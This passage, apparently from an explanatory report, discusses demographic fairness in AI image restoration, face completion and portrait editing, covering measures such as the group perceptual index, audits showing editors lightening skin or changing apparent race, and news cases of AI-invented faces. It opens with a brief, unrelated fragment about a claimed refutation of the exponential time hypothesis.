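Some of those functions may be vulnerable too. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with heavy prompting, derives similar attacks on certain lattice problems used in cryptography. These attacks rest on further assumptions, and the text doesn't claim a practical one. The first theorem is unaffected because it needs only functions that take more than polynomial time to invert, and the new running time is far above polynomial. The refutation also doesn't make any real sampler faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses.

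## What can go wrong when the group frequencies match?

A generator can get every group's share right and still serve one group badly, because a share measures only how many images belong to the group, not what they look like. Ohayon and colleagues illustrate this with dogs and cats. Suppose every blurred picture clearly shows either a dog or a cat. A restorer returns varied, realistic cats for the blurred cats, but the same photograph of one dog for every blurred dog. It would be useless to anyone with a blurred picture of their dog. Yet every dog comes out as a dog and every cat as a cat, so the hit rates are equal (RDP), the totals match (PR), and the shares match for each input (CPR).

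### Why posterior sampling rules out the fixed dog

This restorer satisfies CPR only for the division into dogs and cats, whereas posterior sampling satisfies it for every division. Suppose the fixed dog is one of 1,000 equally probable dogs that fit a blurred picture. A posterior sampler would return it once in 1,000 runs on average, but the restorer returns it every time. If an auditor treats that photograph as its own group, the restorer violates CPR by 99.9 percentage points.

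Counting breeds would also reveal the problem. But a restorer that always produced the same dog for a given breed would pass that count too, as long as the blurred pictures still showed the breed. However the groups are defined, counting them doesn't measure the variation within each group.

Real samplers have milder versions of this fault. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) compares four diffusion-based methods for filling in a masked box in FFHQ portraits. Three of them, including DPS, produced nearly identical faces from run to run. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Qiu and colleagues ran tests with a known posterior and found that some samplers produced outputs from only a small part of a peak, although most of the outputs were plausible.

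Some developers reduce the variation on purpose. *Bridging Information Asymmetry* (2026) describes a face restorer tuned to vary less across 16 runs on the same input, and counts this as an improvement. A user who wants a stable answer may agree. But if many different faces fit the input, a restorer that keeps returning the same one makes the result look more certain than it is.

Drift towards the majority can also happen within a group. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu and colleagues trained a compression model only on African faces, and it still made some of them lighter. In a reference collection, 58% of African faces had the second-darkest skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale and 39% had the darkest. A lightened face may still look African, so the count by race could match the input exactly even if the darkest skin type disappeared.

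### A distance for each group

To measure such faults, Ohayon and colleagues compare whole distributions of images. Write p(x | i) for the distribution of originals in group i, and p̂(x | i) for the distribution of outputs made from that group's inputs. The group perceptual index (GPI) is the statistical distance between the two:

GPI(i) = d( p(x | i), p̂(x | i) )

Perceptual fairness holds when every group has the same GPI. The definition leaves the choice of distance d open. With the total variation distance, GPI is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no images in common. If there are 1,000 equally common dogs, the restorer with the fixed dog has a GPI of 0.999 for dogs. If its cats follow the right distribution, their GPI is 0, so the restorer is very far from perceptual fairness.

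Two related measures separate quality from variety. Group precision is the share of a group's outputs that could be originals from that group. When groups don't overlap, this is the hit rate. Group recall is the share of a group's originals that the restorer could produce from that group's inputs. Always returning the fixed dog gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 0.1% for dogs. Recall is easy to inflate because it depends only on which images the restorer can produce. A restorer that returned the fixed dog 99% of the time and a random dog otherwise would have a recall of 100%, but its GPI would still be 0.99.

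With total variation distance, neither precision nor recall can be lower than 1 − GPI. For precision, the reason is that the distance equals the total excess probability of the images that the restorer produces too often. Some of these images lie outside the group, and the rest are members of the group that come up more often than they should:

GPI = miss rate + excess within the group

The miss rate therefore can't exceed the GPI, so if the GPI is 0.3, the hit rate is at least 70%. A similar limit applies to recall. The originals that the restorer produces too rarely have a total shortfall equal to the GPI, and they include the ones it never produces, so the share it never produces can't exceed the GPI either.

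Ohayon and colleagues conclude from these bounds that perceptual fairness can count as a generalisation of RDP. This is true only in a loose sense, because equal GPIs give all groups the same minimum hit rate, but their actual hit rates can differ. If two groups both have a GPI of 0.5, one might have a hit rate of 50%, while the other has a hit rate of 100% but only half of its proper variety.

### Why the distances can't all be zero, or all equal

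When blurring is severe, no restorer can bring every GPI to zero. Ohayon and colleagues prove this for any two groups whose inputs overlap more than their originals do. Suppose that sharp pictures of dogs and cats never look alike, but some blurred ones could show either. For a group to have a GPI of zero, every blurred picture that could have come from that group must be restored as a member of it. An ambiguous picture can't be restored as both a dog and a cat, so the two groups can't both have a GPI of zero. A restorer can always achieve a GPI of zero for one group, for example by ignoring the input and returning a random picture of a dog.

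A second conflict affects restorers whose outputs, taken together, have exactly the same distribution as the originals. Posterior sampling has this property. For two groups A and B with population shares P(A) and P(B), it means that

P(A)·p(x | A) + P(B)·p(x | B) = P(A)·p̂(x | A) + P(B)·p̂(x | B)

Moving the terms for A to one side and those for B to the other gives

P(A)·[p(x | A) − p̂(x | A)] = P(B)·[p̂(x | B) − p(x | B)]

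If inputs from A produce some image too rarely, inputs from B must produce it too often, and by the same amount once the sizes of the groups are taken into account. Taking absolute values, adding up over all images and halving both sides turns the brackets into total variation distances:

P(A)·GPI(A) = P(B)·GPI(B)

GPI is therefore inversely proportional to group size. In the earlier population of 800 A and 200 B, B's GPI is four times A's. If A-like and B-like pictures from the same group come from the same range of faces, copying the posterior gives GPIs equal to the miss rates, 0.19 for A and 0.76 for B.

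With more than two groups, a group's GPI times its share of the population can't exceed the sum of those products for the other groups. If the majority makes up 60% of the population and no other group has a GPI above 0.3, the majority's GPI is at most 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.2. A majority therefore always does better than the worst-off group unless every GPI is zero. RDP and PR conflict for much the same reason.

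Ohayon and colleagues conclude from this that, as long as the overall distribution stays perfect, improving one group's GPI can only improve the others'. For two groups, this follows directly from the equation. But with three or more, the theorem only sets an upper limit on each GPI, so one group can still gain while another loses.

They also give an example in which the unequal GPIs are easy to calculate. Each original is a number drawn from a standard bell curve, the input adds equally strong noise, and the minority is the 16% of originals above 1. Posterior sampling, the estimator with the lowest squared error, and the most accurate estimator with the right overall distribution all have a worse GPI for the minority. For posterior sampling, the total variation distances are about 0.61 for the minority and 0.11 for the majority. The minority's distance comes entirely from the 61% of its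 outputs that fall below 1, since the sampler doesn't return any value above 1 too often.

Unequal GPIs are weak evidence that a sampler is faulty, because an exact sampler would also produce them. Small groups can also object to CPR because of this inequality.

### Old and young faces

Total variation distance is impractical for photographs because two finite sets of them hardly ever share an image. Ohayon and colleagues instead used the kernel inception distance (KID), which runs both sets through a neural network and measures how far apart their features are. Features are the numbers the network calculates shortly before its answer. The network they used was FairFace's classifier of age and ethnicity.

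They applied KID to the four sets of synthetic portraits described earlier. Each CelebA-HQ photograph was the source of one portrait in every set, which makes the sets more comparable in pose and background. Four diffusion methods, including DDRM and DPS, restored portraits reduced by factors of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Seven other methods were used only for factors of 4 and 8, because their results on smaller inputs were completely wrong.

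Young non-Asian faces did best overall on both hit rate and KID. Old Asian and old non-Asian faces had similar hit rates on the combined label of age and ethnicity, but KID was clearly worse (higher) for old Asian faces in most experiments. This agrees with the separate count of ethnicity. The pattern was similar when the methods removed noise or blur, and when the researchers replaced KID with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of the two clouds. The researchers also tampered with the inputs to make one group's outputs look older, and this ageing showed up in KID but not in the hit rates for ethnicity.

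Group recall, estimated from the same features, also pointed to a loss of variety. At a 16-fold reduction, all four methods had lower recall for young Asian faces than for young non-Asian ones. Pixel accuracy didn't help detect the clear difference in hit rates between these two groups, because it was about the same for both.

The result for old faces depends heavily on using KID. At a 32-fold reduction, nearly all the outputs for both old groups were misses, so total variation distance would have given both groups a GPI close to 1 and hidden the difference, as the hit rates did. KID shows the difference because an old Asian face that comes out young and white is further from its group's originals than an old white face that comes out young and white. One of Ohayon and colleagues' complaints about hit rates is that they treat a near miss as a complete failure. KID avoids this problem, but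 total variation distance, which their theorems about unequal groups use, does not.

The size of the gap between groups also depends on which distance is used. The derivation for two groups still works for the average features that KID compares, but KID is a squared distance. Under the same conditions, an 80/20 split would give the minority 16 times the majority's KID, but only four times its total variation distance.

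### How much to trust these distances

The GPI results depend on the network used to compute them. DINOv2 and CLIP, two general-purpose image networks, gave results that generally matched those from FairFace's classifier, but with smaller gaps between groups. With Inception, the network that KID normally uses, old Asian faces sometimes ranked ahead of old non-Asian ones. Ohayon and colleagues reject that result because it contradicts the separate count of ethnicity. This is reasonable, but it means that they used hit rates to decide which version of the GPI to believe. They also give no error bars, arguing that 1,356 images per group make them unnecessary, which is doubtful for the smaller gaps.

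The restoration test used synthetic portraits because the usual face collections have no ethnicity labels, contain few faces from some groups, and may differ in quality and variety between groups. Synthetic faces can also differ in quality and variety between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that 70% of the West African faces from one image generator were near-duplicates, against 26% of the Northern European ones. Faces from a second generator, Qwen, were more alike than real photographs in every group, and the excess similarity was about 2.2 times as large for non-white groups as for white ones. For a third generator, FLUX.2, the ratio was only 1.1. If the reference portraits of a group are too alike, a restorer that makes members of that group look alike will get a good GPI. The portraits in the restoration test started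 from real photographs, which probably preserved more variety than generating faces from text alone.

Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge that perceptual fairness isn't oblivious. Suppose East Asian and Southeast Asian faces form two groups of equal size, and restoration turns every face in each group into one from the other. Each group then has a total variation GPI of 1, but the merged Asian group can have a GPI of zero.

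As with RDP, a method can easily equalize GPI across groups by treating them all badly. If it returned blank images for everyone, every group would have a GPI of 1. An audit should therefore publish each group's GPI, not just the differences between groups.

Even a GPI of zero for every group doesn't make a restorer useful. If the species is always clear, a restorer could return a random dog for every blurred dog and a random cat for every blurred cat. Both GPIs would be zero, but the outputs would match the inputs only in species. Shrinking the outputs and comparing them with the inputs would reveal this, as would using finer groups, in theory. Ohayon and colleagues note that each input can define its own group, in which case the GPI is the distance from the posterior for that input. Only posterior sampling makes this distance zero for every input, but a tester can't measure the distance,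 for the same reason that nobody can observe CPR directly.

### Later work on quality and variety

No later study seems to have applied GPI to restoration, but researchers who generate medical images use similar measures. *FairGen* (2026) calculates FID separately for each demographic group and reports the variance. For skin images, its method reduced the variance from 862.2 with Stable Diffusion to 317.3, so the standard deviation fell from about 29 FID points to 18. Zero variance, like perceptual fairness, is possible when every group does equally badly.

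*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) avoids this by using a score that combines overall FID with the variation between groups. On chest X-rays grouped by combinations of sex, race and age, its method scored 12.1, against 14.2 and 14.3 for two competitors (lower is better). The score was unreliable for retinal photographs because some of the combined groups were so small that it mostly reflected random variation.

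Mucher and colleagues measured how similar faces generated by three text-to-image models were to others of the same race. Faces classified as Black were the most alike in all three models, and darker-skinned faces were more alike than lighter-skinned ones. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a similar problem with Middle Eastern faces from SDXL and presents a modified version with more varied results. Similarity scores alone can mislead, since a network may be worse at telling members of some groups apart. GPI is less exposed to this problem because it compares each group's outputs with originals from the same group.

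A more practical test is whether a restored image still serves its purpose equally well for each group. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) restored degraded chest X-rays and brain scans with three kinds of model, then ran diagnostic software on the restored images. Heavier noise lowered the pixel accuracy of the restored brain scans by more than 10 decibels, but the software's accuracy at outlining tumours changed by about 3% at most.

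Gaps between groups were less stable. For the X-rays, the researchers tested 36 combinations of a medical finding and a restoration model. Using restored images significantly widened the gap in diagnostic errors between the sexes in eight combinations and never significantly narrowed it. The gap between age groups changed significantly in 12 combinations but widened in only four. Most changes were modest compared with the diagnostic software's existing bias, though some amounted to about five percentage points in the rate of correct diagnoses. Wohlrapp and colleagues also retrained the restoration models, either using images from small groups more often or penalising unequal diagnostic errors, but neither approach helped much.

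## Do image completion and portrait editing keep the attributes of the person shown?

The tests so far mostly used whole pictures that had lost detail. In image completion, part of the picture is sharp and the rest is missing. In portrait editing, the generator receives the whole picture and changes it on request. The same definitions apply to both tasks, but the inputs contain different evidence about the person.

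### What the visible part implies

In completion, the input is the visible part of the picture. If its pixels are unaltered, the likelihood is 1 for every original that contains exactly those pixels and 0 for all others. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the matching originals, and CPR requires each group to appear as often among the completions as among the matching originals.

Suppose someone cuts the head out of a portrait but leaves the neck. If group A is four times as common as group B, but a neck of this colour in this light is 30 times as likely in B, the odds are 30 to 4 in favour of B. About 88% of the completions should show someone from B. A white collar strengthens the evidence because it shows how bright the light was, which helps distinguish dark skin from shadow.

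A face mask hides the nose, mouth and jaw but leaves the eyes, forehead and hair. The visible parts usually reveal a lot about skin colour and age but little about whether a man has a beard. A good sampler would therefore keep the skin colour nearly constant from run to run and vary the beard. *E2F-Net* (2024) describes a harder version of the task, building a whole face from the region around the eyes with a network.

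In a group photograph, the visible people can be evidence about the group a missing person belongs to. Suppose the population is 80% A and 20% B, and a photograph shows four people from B and a fifth whose face is missing. If every photograph showed a random mix of people, the fifth person would have a 20% chance of being from B. But suppose 10% of photographs show people from a single group, such as a family, and 20% of those groups are from B. Four B faces then make it likely that this is a single-group photograph, which raises the chance to about 95%. A model that completes each face without looking at the others would badly underestimate this chance.

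Clothing is more contentious. Suppose 80% of the people who wear a certain uniform are women, and the face is missing from the image. A sampler that returns a woman 80% of the time matches that proportion, but a method that always returns a woman exaggerates it, as does a model whose training photographs show only women in that uniform. Someone may also object to using the 80% at all, on the grounds that a uniform should not count as evidence of sex. Bayes' rule can't settle that objection, just as it can't settle the choice between a census and an equal split.

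### Tests of completed pictures

In an early test, Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, cropped ten artificial portraits below the neck, five of women and five of men. They used image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates 32-by-32-pixel images one pixel at a time, to complete the bodies eight times for each portrait. Of the women's completions, 52.5% showed a bikini or low-cut top. Of the men's, 7.5% were shirtless or in low-cut tops, and 42.5% wore suits or other career clothing.

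The skew probably came from what the model learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web images, rather than from the sampling method. Image GPT generates pixels in a fixed order, so completing a picture from its top part is the same as ordinary generation. Steed and Caliskan also left the model's probabilities unmodified, so the completions are exact draws from the posterior under the model's own prior, without the approximations that diffusion samplers need. They suggest that the cause is sexualised pictures of women on the internet. The test included only five women, so the percentages are very rough, and Steed and Caliskan call it a qualitative case study.

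*A Deep Learning Framework to Reconstruct Face under Mask* (2022) reports that women's faces came out with more masculine features when the masked part was filled in. To correct this, its system first classifies the person's gender and then uses a completion model trained only on men or only on women. This should help when the classifier is right, but a wrong classification will tend to produce a face of the wrong sex. The system also can't satisfy CPR when the visible part of the face leaves the sex in doubt, because it picks only one.

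*HiMFR* (2022) uses a model that can produce several plausible faces for one masked picture, but it keeps only the face with the highest discriminator score. This discards the frequencies that sampling is meant to preserve. It could also favour one race, since Grissom and colleagues found that StyleGAN3's discriminator gave its highest scores mostly to white faces.

Software that anonymises photographs by replacing the face has to change who the person appears to be, but not their apparent race, sex or age. Park, Shaheryar and colleagues (2025) report in *FLUID* that such methods, including RePaint, the completion model mentioned earlier, often alter age and gender. They add that an obviously altered face shows viewers that the picture has been anonymised. Their own method searches for a change that removes the identity while penalising changes to other attributes.

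*FairDeFace* (2025) used the DeepFace software to label faces before and after anonymisation. Three methods preserved the race label only about half the time. In two of the datasets, labels changed unusually often for Black faces and unusually seldom for White women's faces. Some of the changes are due to labelling errors, and the results don't separate completion from other anonymisation methods. No study of face completion seems to have published a full table comparing the demographic groups of the original and output faces, so there is much less evidence than for upsampling.

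### Invented faces in the news

In the best-documented case of an AI-completed face causing harm, Grok invented a face for the immigration agent who shot Renee Good. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* lists misidentification and harassment among the reported consequences. PolitiFact gave a "Pants on Fire" rating to the claim that such pictures showed the agent, and experts told NPR that using AI to unmask anyone is ill-advised.

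This harm came from treating one of many possible faces as a photograph of a particular man, so matching the agent's race, sex and age would not have prevented it. A match might have made the face more convincing, since people who had seen the video would have found nothing obviously wrong with it. A face from the wrong group would also have directed suspicion at people in that group.

Sharpening a blurry video frame can cause similar confusion. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* examines a still, shared thousands of times, from the shooting of a man named Pretti. The general shapes matched the real video, but a kneeling agent had missing and deformed body parts, and a boot looked like a jagged rock. Viewers can notice a deformed body, but they have no such warning when software replaces one normal-looking face with another.

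### An audit of three portrait editors

A portrait editor takes a picture and a written instruction, such as "show this person as a surgeon". The face is fully visible, so its apparent race is usually clear and the posterior for that group is close to 100%. RDP, PR, CPR and SPE can then all hold at once if the editor doesn't change the person's apparent race. Such a change can't be excused as the unavoidable result of an ambiguous input.

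*New Job, New Gender?* (2024) tested this with 54 photographs and 228 neutral prompts, but it judged changes of race from the average pixel value of the skin, which also depends on lighting. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also compared facial features. It used 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven races, two sexes and six age bands. Three editors with downloadable weights applied 20 instructions to each portrait, producing 5,040 pictures. Ten instructions asked for an occupation, such as chief executive or cleaner, and ten concerned ageing, disability or another vulnerable situation. None mentioned race, skin tone or sex.

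Two AI models that can read images, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each output with its source. Their scores indicate that the editors lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of outputs. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. In one example, an editor asked to show a Black woman as a senior executive changed her skin from deep brown to medium tan and altered the texture of her hair.

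The editors changed people's race less often, but the rate varied more between groups. Averaged over the editors, it was 14% for Indian people and 1% for White people. The table gives the rates for each editor.

| Person in the source portrait | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 14.2% | 8.8% | 18.5% |
| Black | 15.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 10.0% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
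| Latino | 11.7% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 3.8% | 15.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 1.7% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| White | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

These figures include faces whose race had only become ambiguous. Even so, about 510 of the 5,040 outputs counted as changes of race, and only about seven of those came from White sources. Seo and colleagues describe a drift towards lighter or more White-looking faces. If even a tenth of the other 500 or so came out White, the errors would be far from the symmetry that SPE requires. The audit doesn't tabulate which race each face changed to, so the exact imbalance is unknown.

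An editor can also avoid changing a person's race by failing to make the requested edit. Step1X-Edit changed race least often overall, but it made little or none of the requested edit in 21.6% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Qwen-Edit. A comparison of editors therefore needs both the rate of race change and the rate of failed edits.

### How much lighter the skin really became

Human ratings showed much less lightening than the AI models' ratings. On a scale where 3 means no change and 4 means slightly lighter, the human averages for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22. The AI averages for the same 500 pictures were 3.46 to 3.64, a shift about three times as large. The human ratings still differed significantly between races, which supports the existence of a gap, but not one as large as in the AI ratings.

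Part of the disagreement may come from rounding. When the two AI scores differ by one point, the published formula rounds their average up, so a 3 (no change) and a 4 count as lightening, while a 3 and a 2 (slightly darker) count as no change. This inflates the lightening rate, though not necessarily more for one race than another. The instructions to the AI models also stated the race of the person in the source portrait, which could have influenced the gap between groups.

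Lighting is another possible cause. If an editor gives people the bright, even light of a studio portrait when it depicts them as chief executives, almost all of them will look paler. This might explain why 44% of White people came out lighter. Lighting doesn't explain the changes of race as easily, because they also involve facial features.

The 5,040 pictures also come from a small sample of people, with only 12 of each race. One person with an unusual appearance or a badly lit photograph can affect 60 outputs. Seo and colleagues present their rates as diagnostic evidence, not as estimates of how often such changes happen in ordinary use.

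In an additional test with 50 occupation prompts, two of the editors produced the stereotypical gender in 84% and 86% of cases. This is weak evidence of a stereotype, because most of the prompts contain "he" or "she". One prompt, about a mechanic who "needs a fancy haircut", uses "he", so an editor that shows a man may be following the text.

### Describing the person in the prompt

Seo and colleagues also tried a remedy that requires no retraining. They used an AI model to describe the person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features without naming a race, then put the description before the instruction, for example as a request to maintain the person's "deep brown skin with warm undertones". They tested this on 500 of the earlier cases, concentrating on FLUX.2-dev, which had changed race most often.

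On the five-point scale for change of race, where 1 means no change, the published scores fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. The drop was small for White people because the editor had rarely changed their race to begin with. The descriptions also lowered the score for carrying out the requested edit by 0.43 points.

The published reductions can't all be right for the full sample. FLUX.2-dev's average score before the remedy was 1.62, and no score can be lower than 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. But the reductions for the seven races, which were almost equally represented, average 0.87. These reductions may come from a selection of badly affected pictures, or they may contain an error. Human raters also saw less unwanted change with the descriptions, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

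Making this a permanent solution would put the extra work on the people whose faces the editors change most. A product could write the description automatically, but the editors would still follow instructions less well. Seo and colleagues argue that editors should instead preserve such attributes unless the user asks for a change.

When completing an image, a description can supply information that the visible part lacks. If a family repairing a torn photograph remembers that the missing man had dark skin and a beard, that knowledge should change which completions are considered likely. If the masked person is a stranger, the description would be a guess, and the completed image would seem to confirm it.

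### Why a larger study found smaller gaps

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, from August 2026, reports more reassuring results on identity preservation. It tested six editors on about 1,070 celebrity photographs, producing around a million images. The editors applied sequences of four edits to each photograph, changing hair, accessories or head direction. Face-recognition software then measured how closely the result resembled the celebrity.

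Most editors reduced similarity to the celebrity by 22% to 33% on average. Most also showed few gender or skin-tone differences of more than three percentage points, the evaluation's threshold for a prominent difference. The main exceptions were Qwen-Edit, which preserved women's identities six to eight points less well than men's on one of the two photograph collections, and the older Flux-Dev, which did about four points worse on darker skin.

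The two studies can both be right, because they tested different kinds of edits. An editor can follow "Add a beanie hat" without changing much of the face, but "Present the person as a senior executive" calls for a new outfit, posture and expression, and the editor may draw on what it has learned about how executives look. The celebrity photographs may also have been easier, because the evaluation kept only those that the face-recognition software already matched well, and the editors may have seen many pictures of the same celebrities in training.

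The measurements also differ. Seo and colleagues asked about skin tone directly, whereas face-recognition software has to recognise people under different lighting, so a moderate change in skin tone may have little effect on its results. A Black man could come out one shade lighter and still match his other photographs.

The large-scale evaluation found clear differences between groups in unrequested changes, such as a new hair colour when the user asked only for a new hairstyle. In the hair test on the collection with skin-tone labels, Nano Banana, Google's image editor, made 32 such changes per 100 edits to dark-skinned men and about 15 or fewer for every other group. But the software that counted these changes tracked only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so lighter skin or a narrower nose would not have counted. Two of the eight tracked features were moustaches and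 beards, which may explain part of the gap between men and women but not the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men.

Editors also made more unrequested changes to older people in most tests. On CelebA, for instance, Nano Banana made 20 unrequested changes per 100 hair edits to older faces and 13 per 100 to younger ones. The evidence that editors preserve older people's identities less well is weaker, because it comes from a collection with only eight older celebrities. In CelebA, which had 116, the few prominent age gaps occurred when the editor turned the head, and those edits preserved younger people's identities less well.

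### What happens after several edits

People often edit a picture several times, using each output as the next input. In the large-scale evaluation, similarity to the celebrity fell with each of the four edits, and the first caused the largest drop. The evaluation recommends against longer sequences. It doesn't report whether the gaps between groups widened from one edit to the next. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) shows five successive edits of wedding pictures from six countries, but only as illustrations, without a count of demographic changes.

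Such a count would be useful because a small imbalance can grow over repeated edits. Suppose 500 pictures show people in group A and 500 show people in group B, and each round of editing changes 5% of the B pictures to A but only 1% of the A pictures to B. After one round, A makes up 52% of the pictures, a change that most audits would miss. Its share is 57% after four rounds and 65% after ten. With further editing it would approach 83%, where equal numbers of pictures change in each direction.

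Errors don't accumulate in this way if they are equal in number in both directions. If each edit turned 1% of each group into the other, A and B would remain at 500 each, although more people would end up in the wrong group with each edit. An audit of a single edit should therefore report the direction of the errors as well as their rate. Someone who wants several changes can limit the drift by requesting them all in one edit of the original photograph.
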